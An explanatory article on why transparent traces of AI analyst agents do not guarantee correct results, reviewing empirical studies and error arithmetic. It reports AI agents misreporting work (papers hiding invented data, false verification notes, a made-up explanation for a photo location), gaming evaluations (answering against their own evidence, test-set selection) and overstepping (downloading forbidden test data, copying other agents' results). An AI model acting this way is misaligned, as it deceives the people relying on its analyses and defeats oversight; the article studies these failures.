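# Trustworthiness of AI-generated analyses: why transparent workflows do not guarantee reliable results

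## How can an analysis be open to inspection and still be wrong?

An AI analyst is an AI agent that takes a dataset and a question, chooses an analysis, runs it and reports a conclusion. The agent is usually a large language model with permission to write and execute code. People in science, social science, medicine and finance now give such agents work that a statistician or research assistant used to do. Most of these agents leave a trace, which is a stored record of their steps, code, intermediate outputs and stated reasons. An outsider can use the trace to see how the agent produced a number, but this does not show that the number is right.

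### One run from start to finish

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whether greater immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three teams of human researchers had already worked on this question with the same data. Each run began with a folder containing five waves of the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a cross-national opinion survey, from 1985 to 2016, and country-level figures on immigration, national income, inequality and social spending.

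The agent first had to write a plan of at most 750 words, without running any code, that specified the countries, survey waves, measure of immigration and statistical model. It then wrote a script that loaded and cleaned the survey files, fitted the models and saved a table of estimates. Next, it had to judge whether the data supported the hypothesis, choosing "support", "lack of support" or "not testable", and justify its choice in writing. It also had to produce a log file listing software versions, data steps, row counts, implementation decisions and errors. No person intervened between the first prompt and the last file.

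In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity an analysis sets out to estimate. The instructions here specified two, the effect of a one-percent increase in a country's immigrant stock and the effect of one additional migrant per 1,000 inhabitants. A fork is a point where two or more choices are defensible. For example, Claude Code's plans usually put the stock of immigrants and the flow of new arrivals into the same model to separate their effects. Codex usually gave each its own model, on the grounds that the two move together and their effects are hard to separate in a joint model. A specification is one complete set of choices at every fork, and a single run can contain dozens.

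Each specification returns an estimate, normally with a p-value and a confidence interval. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Both calculations assume the data and the model are correct, so both can look normal even when the analysis uses a misread column.

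The finished folder has high inspectability, meaning that an outsider can see what was done to reach the result. It should also have computational reproducibility, meaning that the same data and code give the same numbers when run again. Anyone can check both by opening the folder and running the script. Reliability is how often a process yields correct conclusions on the kind of question at hand. It is a property of the agent and the type of task, so a single folder cannot show it. Measuring it requires many conclusions and an independent source of right answers. Such measurements are scarce. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that reported evaluations of research agents mostly measure whether the agent completed its task, with scientific value inferred from completion.

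### Why reliability may not be enough for trust

The philosopher Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that even high measured reliability would not settle whether to trust an AI analyst. Trusting something involves at least relying on it, and on this account reliance is appropriate only when the outcome is safe, meaning that it could not easily have failed to happen. A parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump because of a design flaw is statistically reliable, but nobody should trust it. The same applies to beliefs. A person can know that their lottery ticket has lost by reading the result in a respected newspaper, but not by reasoning from the odds alone, even though that conclusion is almost certainly right.

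Pritchard argues that generative AI resembles the parachute. Its outputs are mostly accurate because it imitates how an expert would respond, but the same process easily produces fabrications. Believing a claim only because the AI produced it therefore doesn't give you knowledge, though believing it after checking it independently can.

How far this argument applies to an AI analyst is debatable. It mainly concerns a model that answers from what it absorbed in training, whereas an agent that computes a mean from a file bases its answer on that file. Pritchard doubts that agents will escape the problem, since they extend the same models, but does not argue the point. The question also seems partly empirical, since one can vary the prompt or the data slightly and see how easily the conclusion changes.

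Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, holds that an algorithm's output is justified because a reliable algorithm produced it, whether or not anyone can see how the algorithm works. Humphreys has objected that radical errors should count against an algorithm however rarely they occur, and Durán (2025) responds to this objection in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that human scientists' minds are opaque too, so anyone who demands full transparency before trusting AI-based science would have to stop trusting scientists. Peters does not think accuracy alone is enough, and also wants validation, monitoring and reasonably faithful explanations from the developers.

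These disputes are more about a model's inner workings than the files it produces. Still, the existence of a record does not justify trusting a result on any of these accounts. Durán bases that trust on the reliability of the process, and Pritchard bases it on an independent check that somebody actually carries out.

### The income code

The 1996 wave of the ISSP uses 999,996 to mean "no answer" in its household income column. This code caused trouble in the runs that Alizadeh and colleagues studied. The incomes that follow are invented.

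Take ten respondents. Nine report an income of 30,000 and one gives no answer. An AI analyst that treats the column as a list of incomes computes

(9 × 30,000 + 999,996) / 10 = 126,999.6

The analysis gives 126,999.6, more than four times the mean of 30,000 among those who answered. The code runs without an error message, and the complete log records that the script read and used all ten rows. Every re-run on every machine gives the same result. A reviewer who goes through the script line by line finds that the function is correct and is called correctly.

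*Beyond Reproducible Research* (Peng, 2026) distinguishes statements about the data at hand from inferences about the world beyond them. It is correct to say that the mean of this column is 126,999.6, but false to say that this is the mean income.

The number in the toy case is absurd enough to notice, but the same error can produce a plausible one. Analysts often take logarithms of income before averaging, which reduces the influence of extreme values. Averaging the same ten entries this way and converting back gives a typical income of about 42,600, which looks ordinary. In a regression where income is one of many control variables, the average may not appear in the output at all.

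An analyst who recognises 999,996 as a code for missing income must still choose whether to drop the respondent or estimate the income from other answers. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, agents tried to reproduce a published study that did not document this choice in its main text or supplement. Three other choices about the sample were also undocumented. The agents had to guess, they guessed differently from run to run, and the number of respondents in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000 per outcome.

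The same column also mixes currencies and time periods. According to the documentation at GESIS, the German archive that distributes the survey, the figures are yearly incomes in dollars for Australia, monthly net incomes in francs for Switzerland, and monthly net incomes in thousands of lire for Italy. An analyst who removes every 999,996 and then averages across countries gets a meaningless number, again without an error message.

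One remedy is to write the assumption into the code. Peng shows how to define "a column with no missing values" so that the program stops if it meets a blank or −99, a common missing-value code. A completed run shows only that the data passed the checks the analyst thought to include, so a different missing-value code, such as 999,996, would still get through.

### An older argument about reproducible research

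Statisticians debated this question before there were AI analysts. During the 2000s and 2010s, after researchers could not reconstruct several prominent results, many journals began asking authors for their data and code. The Simply Statistics blog post *Treading a New Path for Reproducible Research* (2013) welcomed the benefits but objected that reproducibility does not guarantee a valid or correct analysis. Leek and Peng (2015) made the case at more length in *Reproducible Research Can Still Be Wrong*. They distinguished reproducibility, the ability to recompute a result from the same data, from replicability, the chance that an independent experiment on the same question gives a consistent result. A perfectly reproducible analysis can leave out a confounder (a third factor that drives both the supposed cause and the supposed effect), rest on a poor study design or mishandle missing data.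 Leek and Peng argued that reproducibility helps people identify bad analyses faster but does not prevent them, and that it relies on referees who often lack the time and training to find the errors.

A well-known economics study linked high public debt to slow growth and became an important argument for austerity. When Herndon and colleagues reworked the analysis, they found a spreadsheet error that had left out a few countries and an unusual weighting of the data that had produced the apparent threshold beyond which debt hurts growth. Peng (2015) notes that the weighting was the more serious problem. The critics could find both faults because the analysis was reproducible, but its openness had not kept it from being wrong or from influencing policy in the meantime.

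Checking of this kind can take a very long time. Baggerly and colleagues spent more than 1,500 hours trying to reproduce one computational biology study. Peng cites this figure in arguing that sharing data and code proves nothing until someone does the checking. When human analysts did the work, the speed at which they could write code at least limited how much there was to check.

### Five gaps between seeing and being right

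A fully visible analysis can be wrong in at least five ways, and a check that catches one kind of error may miss another.

An error may be visible in the workflow without anyone noticing it. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged the two tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so the software paired every row with every other row and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. In another run, a merge that kept only rows with a match in both tables dropped a whole year of data without warning. *Fail Loudly* calls these silent errors, meaning that the computation succeeds and the output looks plausible, but the answer is wrong. Counting the rows would have exposed either error.

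An error in an open trace can still go unnoticed unless someone thinks to check for it, and traces are long. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), who built a research agent for scientists, describe in *DiscoveryAgent* tens of thousands of lines of generated code in a single project. They distinguish transparency, which makes the evidence available, from auditability, which lets a reader question it. In one test, they altered a report to inflate a data-coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six automated auditors caught the change, because the summary in the trace only pointed to another file that held the true value. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) likewise warns that storing prompts, tool calls and intermediate outputs does not by itself make a system auditable.

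*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) defines a research agent as auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, and without re-running experiments or reconstructing the reasoning from logs. Many traces fail this standard. The paper cites evaluators who spent hours working through one AI system's code and logs to find out what it had actually optimised, which took nearly as much effort as doing the research themselves.

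The income code is a different sort of problem, because detecting it requires the survey's codebook, which is not part of the trace. In problems of this kind, the data or the assumptions about the data are wrong, even if the agent processed the data flawlessly. Other examples are confounding and an estimand that does not match the question. For instance, a model can estimate very precisely how attitudes differ between countries with many and few immigrants, when the question was how attitudes change within a country as immigration rises. The code correctly estimates the difference between countries, so a reader needs to know something about the subject to see the mistake.

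The written report, often the only part that people read, may also fail to match the analysis. A language model writes it after the computation, and nothing ensures that the two agree. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that produce complete research papers. Both occasionally invented synthetic datasets or used only part of the data they had received, and the papers did not mention it. The problem is common enough that *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents a tool for comparing agent-written papers with the code and runs behind them.

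An AI agent's answer can also contradict its own assessment of the evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the data behind the correct answer to a benchmark question. Agents often noted that the remaining data did not support an answer, then gave the expected answer anyway. The benchmark marked it correct, as would a reader who saw only the answer.

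Omissions are even harder to detect, because a trace lists what an agent did, not the tests it should have run. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found that agents often settle on a hypothesis without testing it, ignore results they collected themselves, and keep a belief despite evidence against it. The log of such a run can still be complete. In the immigration experiment of Alizadeh and colleagues, three of the twenty Codex runs delivered only two specifications each, while the most thorough delivered 58. Readers can see that the three runs fell short by comparing them with their plans, since every Codex plan implied at least 14 specifications by the researchers' count. Without a plan written in advance, readers have to work out for themselves what a competent analysis would include.

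The remaining problem is selection, because the reported result may be one of many. Suppose an analyst runs twenty unrelated tests of nonexistent effects and counts any p-value below 0.05 as a finding. The chance of at least one finding is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Specifications fitted to the same data are related, so the figure will differ, but a favourable result still means less when there are more to choose from. Luo and colleagues found this kind of selection built into both systems they tested. The step that chose which experiments to write up had access to scores on the test set, the data held back for the final evaluation, and it favoured experiments that did well there even when their training or validation results were weak.

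Selection can also happen between the estimates and the verdict. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, "support" verdicts rose from 2 runs in 20 to 18 in 20, while the estimates hardly changed. The unfavourable estimates were still in the folder, so a reader who checked the results table would have seen weak evidence for a hypothesis that the conclusion presented as confirmed. Selection across runs is worse, because if someone runs an agent twenty times and passes on one folder, the trace in that folder may be complete and accurate but won't show the other nineteen runs.

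### The arithmetic of checking

A check is anything that lets some analyses pass and rejects others: a referee, a re-run, a second AI. How much it helps depends on three quantities. Let e be the share of analyses that are wrong. Let c be the catch rate, the share of the wrong ones that the check detects. Let f be the share of sound analyses that the check rejects by mistake. Of all analyses, a share e(1 − c) is wrong and passes, and a share (1 − e)(1 − f) is sound and passes. So among those that pass, the share that is wrong is

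e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 20% of 1,000 analyses are wrong (e = 0.20) and that review rejects 10% of the sound ones (f = 0.10). Then 200 analyses are wrong and 800 are sound, and 720 of the sound ones pass.

| Catch rate c | Wrong analyses that pass | Sound analyses that pass | Share wrong among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 176 | 720 | 19.6% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 720 | 12.2% |
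| 0.90 | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |

The check in the top row reduces the share of wrong analyses only from 20% to 19.6%, because it rejects wrong analyses only slightly more often than sound ones. It also takes time and throws out 80 sound analyses. Passing a check multiplies the odds that an analysis is wrong by (1 − c)/(1 − f), where c is the share of wrong analyses the check rejects and f is the share of sound ones it rejects. When c equals f, that factor is 1, so passing the check gives no information about whether the analysis is wrong.

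How far a passed check can be trusted depends on how many analyses were wrong to begin with. If half are wrong, a check that catches 90% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 10% of the correct ones still leaves 10% wrong among those that pass.

The formula has no term for inspectability. A trace can help only by raising c or lowering f, and only if a person or program uses it well. Also, c is an average over different kinds of error. Say that of the 200 wrong analyses, 100 have a report that contradicts the computation and 100 rest on a misread column like the one with the income code. An audit that compares reports with traces might catch all of the first group and none of the second. Its catch rate would be 0.5 and the share wrong would fall to 12.2%, but repeating the same audit would not lower it further. Queen and colleagues describe their audit results as a measure of how well auditors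 find errors in traces, not of scientific correctness.

### What only a trace can reveal

Traces are still worth keeping, because without them the chance of catching some errors is close to zero. A paper that reports the best of many experiments can look exactly like one that reports the only experiment. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether AI-written papers contained methodological flaws of this sort. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is close to guessing, and 74% of the time with logs and code. Queen and colleagues' automated auditors also did far worse when they had only the report.

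Queen and colleagues also needed their own trace to find a data leak. Their agent downloaded the test data, against instructions, while building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations. A leak of that kind looks just like good performance in the final score. An auditing agent traced some cached predictions back to the download and identified the round of work in which it happened. The team restored the state saved before that round, blocked the download addresses and reran the rest.

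Berthold gives a smaller example in a personal essay, though it is an anecdote and names no model. Someone asked an AI where a photograph was taken. It named the exact spot and explained persuasively how the visible objects and the type of light pointed there. The log showed that it had read the location from the image file's metadata. The explanation was false even though the answer was right, and only the log could have revealed that.

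Outsiders often cannot challenge an analysis without a record of how it was done. *Reproducible Research* (2020) observes that claims from irreproducible studies may well be true, but that such studies do not provide evidence for them. Alizadeh and colleagues measured how much the record helps by asking the two agents to recompute 72 coefficients from the published immigration study. With the original authors' code, both agents reproduced essentially all of them to the third decimal. With the description of the methods and the published results but no code, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% in full and Codex 39%. Part of the difference came from how the original authors had handled the value 999,996, which they had documented only in their archived code.

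## How often are traceable AI analyses wrong, and at which step?

Kosmos, an AI analyst that Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, links every statement in its reports to either a published paper or the code notebook that produced the result. A user supplies a dataset and a research goal, and the system works for up to 12 hours, running many analyses and literature searches in parallel. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

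In *Kosmos* (2025), the system's developers, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, asked expert scientists to mark 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted. The experts did not see the code or papers behind each statement, so they had to redo the analysis or search the literature themselves. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

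| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

About one in five statements was wrong, even though each had a link. A Kosmos report contains three or four narratives of about 25 claims each, so at this rate a typical narrative would have about five wrong claims.

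Syntheses were the least accurate, and some of their errors may come from the findings they combine. If a synthesis needs one data finding and one literature finding, and their errors are independent, both will be right 0.855 × 0.821 = 70% of the time. Adding a second data finding lowers this to 60%, about the measured rate for syntheses, even if Kosmos combines the findings without error. Mitchener and colleagues suspect the cause is Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and both explanations could be true.

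In one case study, Kosmos got the numbers right but went too far in interpreting them. It analysed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice, and its estimates for the 15 most affected substances matched those of the human researchers almost perfectly (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit). It then ruled out the possibility that the brain was making certain molecules from scratch instead of recycling them. The data showed amounts at a single moment, not rates of production, so they could not settle the question, as Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge.

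The percentages are rough. With only 19 syntheses, a 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 36% to 77%, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because statements in the same report can share a mistake. The developers ran the test themselves and chose the three reports, which they call representative. Experts marked a statement as refuted if their own analysis gave a different result, so some of the errors may be disagreements between two sound analyses. The test did not measure whether the analyses Kosmos chose were worth doing.

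### An outside test of Kosmos

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) checked three hypotheses that Kosmos proposed in radiation biology. They calculated how well the genes Kosmos picked predicted an outcome, then did the same for thousands of randomly chosen genes or gene sets. If random genes do equally well, the data give no particular reason to believe the hypothesis.

The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes before irradiation would show a stronger response in the genes switched on by p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. Across four cell lines, the correlation was weak and negative (−0.40), and 75.6% of random gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong, positive or negative. Nusrat and Nusrat classify the hypothesis as false, but "unsupported" may be fairer because four cell lines are too few to refute much. Four cell lines can be ranked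 in only 24 ways, so even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance one time in twelve.

The second hypothesis was that two genes, OGT and CDO1, would predict how strongly breast cancer cells respond to radiation. OGT had a correlation of 0.23, which about a third of random genes matched. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, which only 39 in 10,000 random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat consider the CDO1 result a real discovery, but they tested it on the dataset that Kosmos had already analysed. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching thousands of genes, it is unsurprising that the gene beats 99.6% of them, and only fresh data could show whether the pattern is real.

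The third was a 12-gene score for predicting whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. Its concordance index in 248 patients was 0.613. This index is roughly the share of patient pairs that the score puts in the right order, and guessing gives 0.5. The result was better than about 98% of random 12-gene scores. But 37% of the random scores were associated with at least as large a difference in risk, so Nusrat and Nusrat call the result uncertain.

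Three hypotheses are too few to give an error rate. Still, the weaknesses that Nusrat and Nusrat found arose because Kosmos presented patterns as discoveries without testing how easily chance could produce them, not because of bugs in the code.

### Good plans and faulty code

In a clinical study, much of what went wrong happened between the plan and the code. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, followed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 through five stages of an analysis, from choosing a question to writing up the results. The data came from 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. An earlier published study of the same data, with its code, served as the reference. In nine runs, the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine, it wrote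 its own statistical plan and carried it out, and in the last nine, it carried out a plan that the researchers supplied.

The agent chose suitable methods in all nine of its plans, including Cox regression, a standard model of how quickly patients reach an outcome. The main output of Cox regression is the hazard ratio, which here compares the rates at which patients reached good vision when their starting vision differed by five letters on an eye chart. Simpler calculations were also dependable. For example, the median time to good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run.

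However, the two best plans led to some of the worst scripts. One plan specified vision as a continuous variable, but the script treated it as categorical and crashed. The other plan excluded the number of injections from the model, but the script included it, which gave a hazard ratio of 1.329 instead of the reference value of 1.434. The vaguest plan led to the most accurate selection of patients.

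The agent also repeated the same errors when it started again from scratch. In two of its three modes of use, all six runs with self-written plans dropped the same 184 eyes, because the code used a strict inequality at a cut-off where the reference did not. The effect on the result was small in this case. Five of those runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter, or about 1.44 per five letters (1.075^5), almost exactly the reference value.

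When the researchers supplied the plan, seven of the eight completed runs selected the right number of eyes. But four of the eight reported hazard ratios between 1.22 and 1.26, well below the reference. The main cause was again the injection count, which the agent included even though the plan had said to leave it out and explained why. One of these runs also split the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This mistake made the model look better by raising the concordance index from 0.749 to 0.867.

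The agent almost always copied its numbers correctly from the logs into the results. The longer narrative summaries were weaker. A clinician judged 8 of the 17 to be fully satisfactory, 7 to have smaller problems, and 2 to contain errors that could mislead a doctor. In one of these two, the agent claimed that a drug was superior, although the reference study had found no difference. In the other, it reported that patients who started with better vision kept good vision for a shorter time. Faulty code had produced this backwards result. A sensible interpretation would have caught the error, but the agent presented the result as a paradox.

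Wu and colleagues tested one model on one already cleaned dataset. Later checks showed that their reference, a published analysis, violated an assumption of Cox regression and treated observations from the same patient as independent. The agent had made the same omissions without testing for them, although it ran the standard checks in 17 of 18 runs when asked. Agreement with a published analysis is therefore an imperfect measure of correctness.

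Simulated data avoid this problem because the true answer is known. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, reused a 2016 competition in which teams of statisticians each wrote one script to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets they could not see. They gave the same instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 twenty times. Three scripts failed to run. Of the other 17, eight did about as well as middle-ranked human entries on average error, and none matched the best. Five were far off, with typical errors from 3 to about 219 billion standard deviations of the outcome, when statisticians usually call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large.

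The eight good scripts all used an existing software package for a method called causal forests. The worst tried to program a weighting method from scratch and made conceptual mistakes, such as giving extra weight to the observations with the most estimation error. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because its human competitors were specialists who had chosen to enter the contest, and because in ordinary work an agent would see its results and would probably detect an effect of several billion standard deviations. It would be less likely to detect an error like the one that shifted Wu and colleagues' hazard ratio from 1.43 to 1.26.

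### Estimates that the data cannot support

Some wrong results come from code that runs without errors. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, a research agent for astrophysics, on 14 computing tasks. Without the documentation for the physics software, the agent scored 0.15 out of 1, and about 47% of trials ran properly with suitable settings but computed the wrong thing. With the documentation, it scored 0.85. The tests mainly used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

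More open tasks produced a failure that a manual would not fix. In one, the agent used data on exploding stars to estimate the share of dark energy in the universe and the Hubble constant, the universe's present rate of expansion. All four completed trials got the dark energy share right. The Hubble constant cannot be determined from these data without knowing how bright the stars really are. The agent's estimate merely reflected the range of 50 to 90 that it had allowed at the start, but it reported the figure as a measurement and never warned that the data could not determine the constant. The missing warning is a fairer criticism than one of Rawat and Flek's, that the agent should not have estimated the constant at all, because their published prompt asks for it.

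In another task, five trials estimated the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy. The results differed by a factor of almost 800, and three trials returned physically implausible values for how concentrated the dark matter was. None added a caveat to its estimates.

Even when an AI states that it has checked a result, that statement can be worthless. *AI Cosplaying as Astrophysicists* (2026) describes an agent that the experimenters had deliberately made too trusting. The agent had to calculate the ratio of a black hole's brightness to its theoretical limit. It gave 560, when the right answer was about 0.5, and wrote in its verification note that it had confirmed the formula and the units.

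### Errors that shrink and errors that persist

Two benchmarks sort errors by the step at which they occur. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, gave agents the research question from a published machine-learning paper, withheld its method and conclusions, and checked whether they could rediscover its main finding. The score, F1, combines precision P (the share of the agent's claims that match the paper) and recall R (the share of the paper's claims that the agent found):

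F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did best, averaging 46.7 out of 100 over 30 tasks. Codex with GPT-5 scored 41.9. Most of these runs date from August 2025, so the scores are well out of date. Most errors arose in planning the research or forming the conclusion, and fewer in writing or running the code.

For example, in one paper, researchers tested whether language models treat patients differently by race. They removed every sign of race from clinical notes, then added back a single label and compared the model's answers. The agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues about the patient, so the comparison was flawed even though the code worked. Agents may have lost points for some valid findings that the original paper had missed, but Wang and colleagues found that these made up at most about 11% of the unmatched claims. On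 a smaller set of tasks that needed heavier computation, however, the main problem was implementation and execution.

*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on questions about scientific datasets, most of them synthetic so that the right answers were known. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest overall on open-ended questions, at 58.3%, but its accuracy depended heavily on the type of question.

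| What the question asks for | GPT-5.4 accuracy |
|---|---|
| A description of the data | 94.8% |
| An inference from a sample to a wider population | 67.3% |
| Patterns that suggest a hypothesis | 53.8% |
| The effect of an intervention | 52.8% |
| The process that produced the data | 47.0% |
| A prediction of unseen values | 34.5% |

Shi and colleagues identified the first error in each wrong answer and assigned it to one of five steps: understanding the task, choosing the variables, choosing or applying the method, working out how the variables relate, and drawing the conclusion. Weak models often failed early; small Llama models, for instance, often picked the wrong variables. Stronger models made fewer early errors, and their remaining failures came later. GPT-5.4 mostly chose or applied the wrong method, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro more often misjudged how variables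 were related. First errors in the conclusion were less common, peaking at about 10% on questions of statistical inference. This understates how many conclusions were bad, because analyses that had already gone wrong at an earlier step were not counted there.

Shi and colleagues compared stronger and weaker models at roughly one time and did not follow them over the years, so their results are limited evidence that the errors persist. Training may also remove some of the errors at later steps. When they trained a small Llama model on similar synthetic questions, its score rose from 5% to 55%, close to GPT-5.4's, though part of that gain may come from learning the style of the test. The models also gave a single structured answer, whereas an agent can run code, look at the output and try again.

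### Is calculation still a problem?

The best current models rarely make mistakes on well-defined problems. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that is hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. In October 2026 they reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run code, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right.

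At first GPT-6 Astra's score looked lower. When the researchers examined the answers they had marked wrong, they found subtle errors in several of the experts' own solutions, and in each of those cases the model had been right. Measured error rates can therefore overstate how often a strong model is wrong, because the answer key is wrong too. (The opposite is also possible, since nobody has the same reason to re-examine a problem on which the model and the expert agree.)

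The one problem that no model solved was the reverse of the others. It gave a curve and asked for an equation that could have produced it, which is closer to what a data analyst does. A single problem is weak evidence, especially since Chandra and colleagues say that its solution involves some play on the wording.

Not every model calculates this well. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 27 of the 50 problems, though updated results on the easier university-level questions of the benchmark *Physics* (2025) put it at 88.2%, close to GPT-6 Astra's 90.4%. Some of the weaker models' mistakes on the research problems would look convincing to a non-specialist. For example, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight GLM 5.3 took formulas for five dimensions from a real, relevant paper, which they could have linked to, and applied them to a problem in four.

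Comparisons within a single system suggest that interpretation is the weaker step. Kosmos did much better on data analyses than on syntheses, and GPT-5.4 did much better at describing data than at explaining them. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's 98% with Kosmos's 57.9% for syntheses is less reliable, because the figures come from different systems and are almost a year apart. None of the tests of open-ended data analysis described here used a model as recent as GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5, so today's error rate on that work could be much lower.

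Many of the failures, however, happened before there was any result to interpret, when an agent chose a comparison that could not answer the question or wrote a formula that contradicted its own plan. The physics problems left agents little of this work because they specified what to calculate. Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation appears only late in research, after someone has found a good question and turned it into a solvable problem. Their impression from experience, which they could not quantify, is that current agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first is too hard, and tend to propose new problems full of uninteresting detail.

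## Do AI analysts given the same data disagree as human analysts do?

Many empirical questions have more than one defensible answer because competent analysts can interpret a vague term differently or make different analytical choices. Researchers investigate this through many-analyst studies, in which independent analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data. The spread of their results is called the dispersion.

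### How much people disagree

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, describe an early study in which 29 human teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. In another study, 73 teams examined the effect of immigration on support for social policy and disagreed even about whether it was positive or negative. In a third, 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about trading in European stock index futures. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, note that the dispersion among those teams' results was comparable to the statistical uncertainty within any one team's analysis.

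Such studies may exaggerate the problem if their organisers chose questions on which analysts were likely to disagree. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, instead drew a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and took one claim from each. At least five analysts reanalysed the data behind each claim, producing 504 reanalyses. Only 34% of the 396 estimates that could be compared with the original came within 0.05 of it in Cohen's d, which measures effects in standard deviations. Conclusions matched more often, with analysts reaching the original conclusion in 74% of reanalyses, a null or inconclusive result in 24%, and the opposite conclusion in 2%. Still, the analysts unanimously upheld the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims.

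Results were not noticeably more robust when samples were larger or when analysts rated themselves as more expert, but analysts agreed with the original conclusion about 13% more often for experiments than for observational studies, which usually involve more analytic choices. The true dispersion could be larger than these figures suggest, because the analysts had seen the original papers and may have stayed close to their methods. It could also be smaller, if some analysts deliberately looked for alternatives to those methods.

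### One dataset, 150 agents

In March 2026, Gao and Xiao repeated the design of the finance study with AI agents. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code 150 times, 100 with Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with the larger Opus 4.6. The data covered every trade and best price quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index, and contained about 7 billion rows. Each agent had to choose its own measures and methods, estimate the yearly change in six features of the market, and deliver its code, a table of estimates and a written report. The agents worked in isolated containers because, in trial runs without isolation, they had found and copied one another's results.

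The agents first worked independently. They then revised their reports after reading two written reviews by other AI agents, and again after seeing the five reports with the highest review scores. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas the human study took roughly 27 person-years.

The table shows the first-stage results. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the estimates, in percentage points per year. The last column gives the share of the variance among the 150 estimates that a single fork accounts for.

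| Feature of the market | Median change per year | Interquartile range | Most influential fork | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (how closely prices follow a random walk) | −0.06% | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted spread (gap between best buying and selling prices) | −6.21% | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Realized spread (what suppliers of liquidity earn) | 4.75% | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
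| Trading volume | 5.84% | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility within the day | 3.08% | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Price impact (how far trades move prices) | −10.31% | 10.34 | Which measure to use | 62% |

Sampling noise cannot explain most of this disagreement. For four of the six features, the interquartile range was more than three times the median agent's standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty from sampling.

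A single analytical choice explains most of the variance in estimates for only three features. Several choices together are needed to explain the variance for efficiency. In an earlier version of the paper, *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026), Gao and Xiao divided the agents that used one family of efficiency measures by two further choices, and found interquartile ranges of only 0.02 to 0.34 within the resulting groups. For volatility, agents that made the same choice between logarithms and raw values nearly agreed, yet that choice explains just 21% of the variance. The reason is probably a few extreme estimates, which can inflate the variance while barely affecting the interquartile range.

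### Dollars or shares

Trading volume is the clearest example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the number of shares traded falls by 4% in a year while the price of a share rises by 10%. Dollar volume is the number of shares times the price, so it changes by a factor of

0.96 × 1.10 = 1.056

An analyst who counts dollars reports a rise of 5.6% and one who counts shares reports a fall of 4%, though neither has made a mistake.

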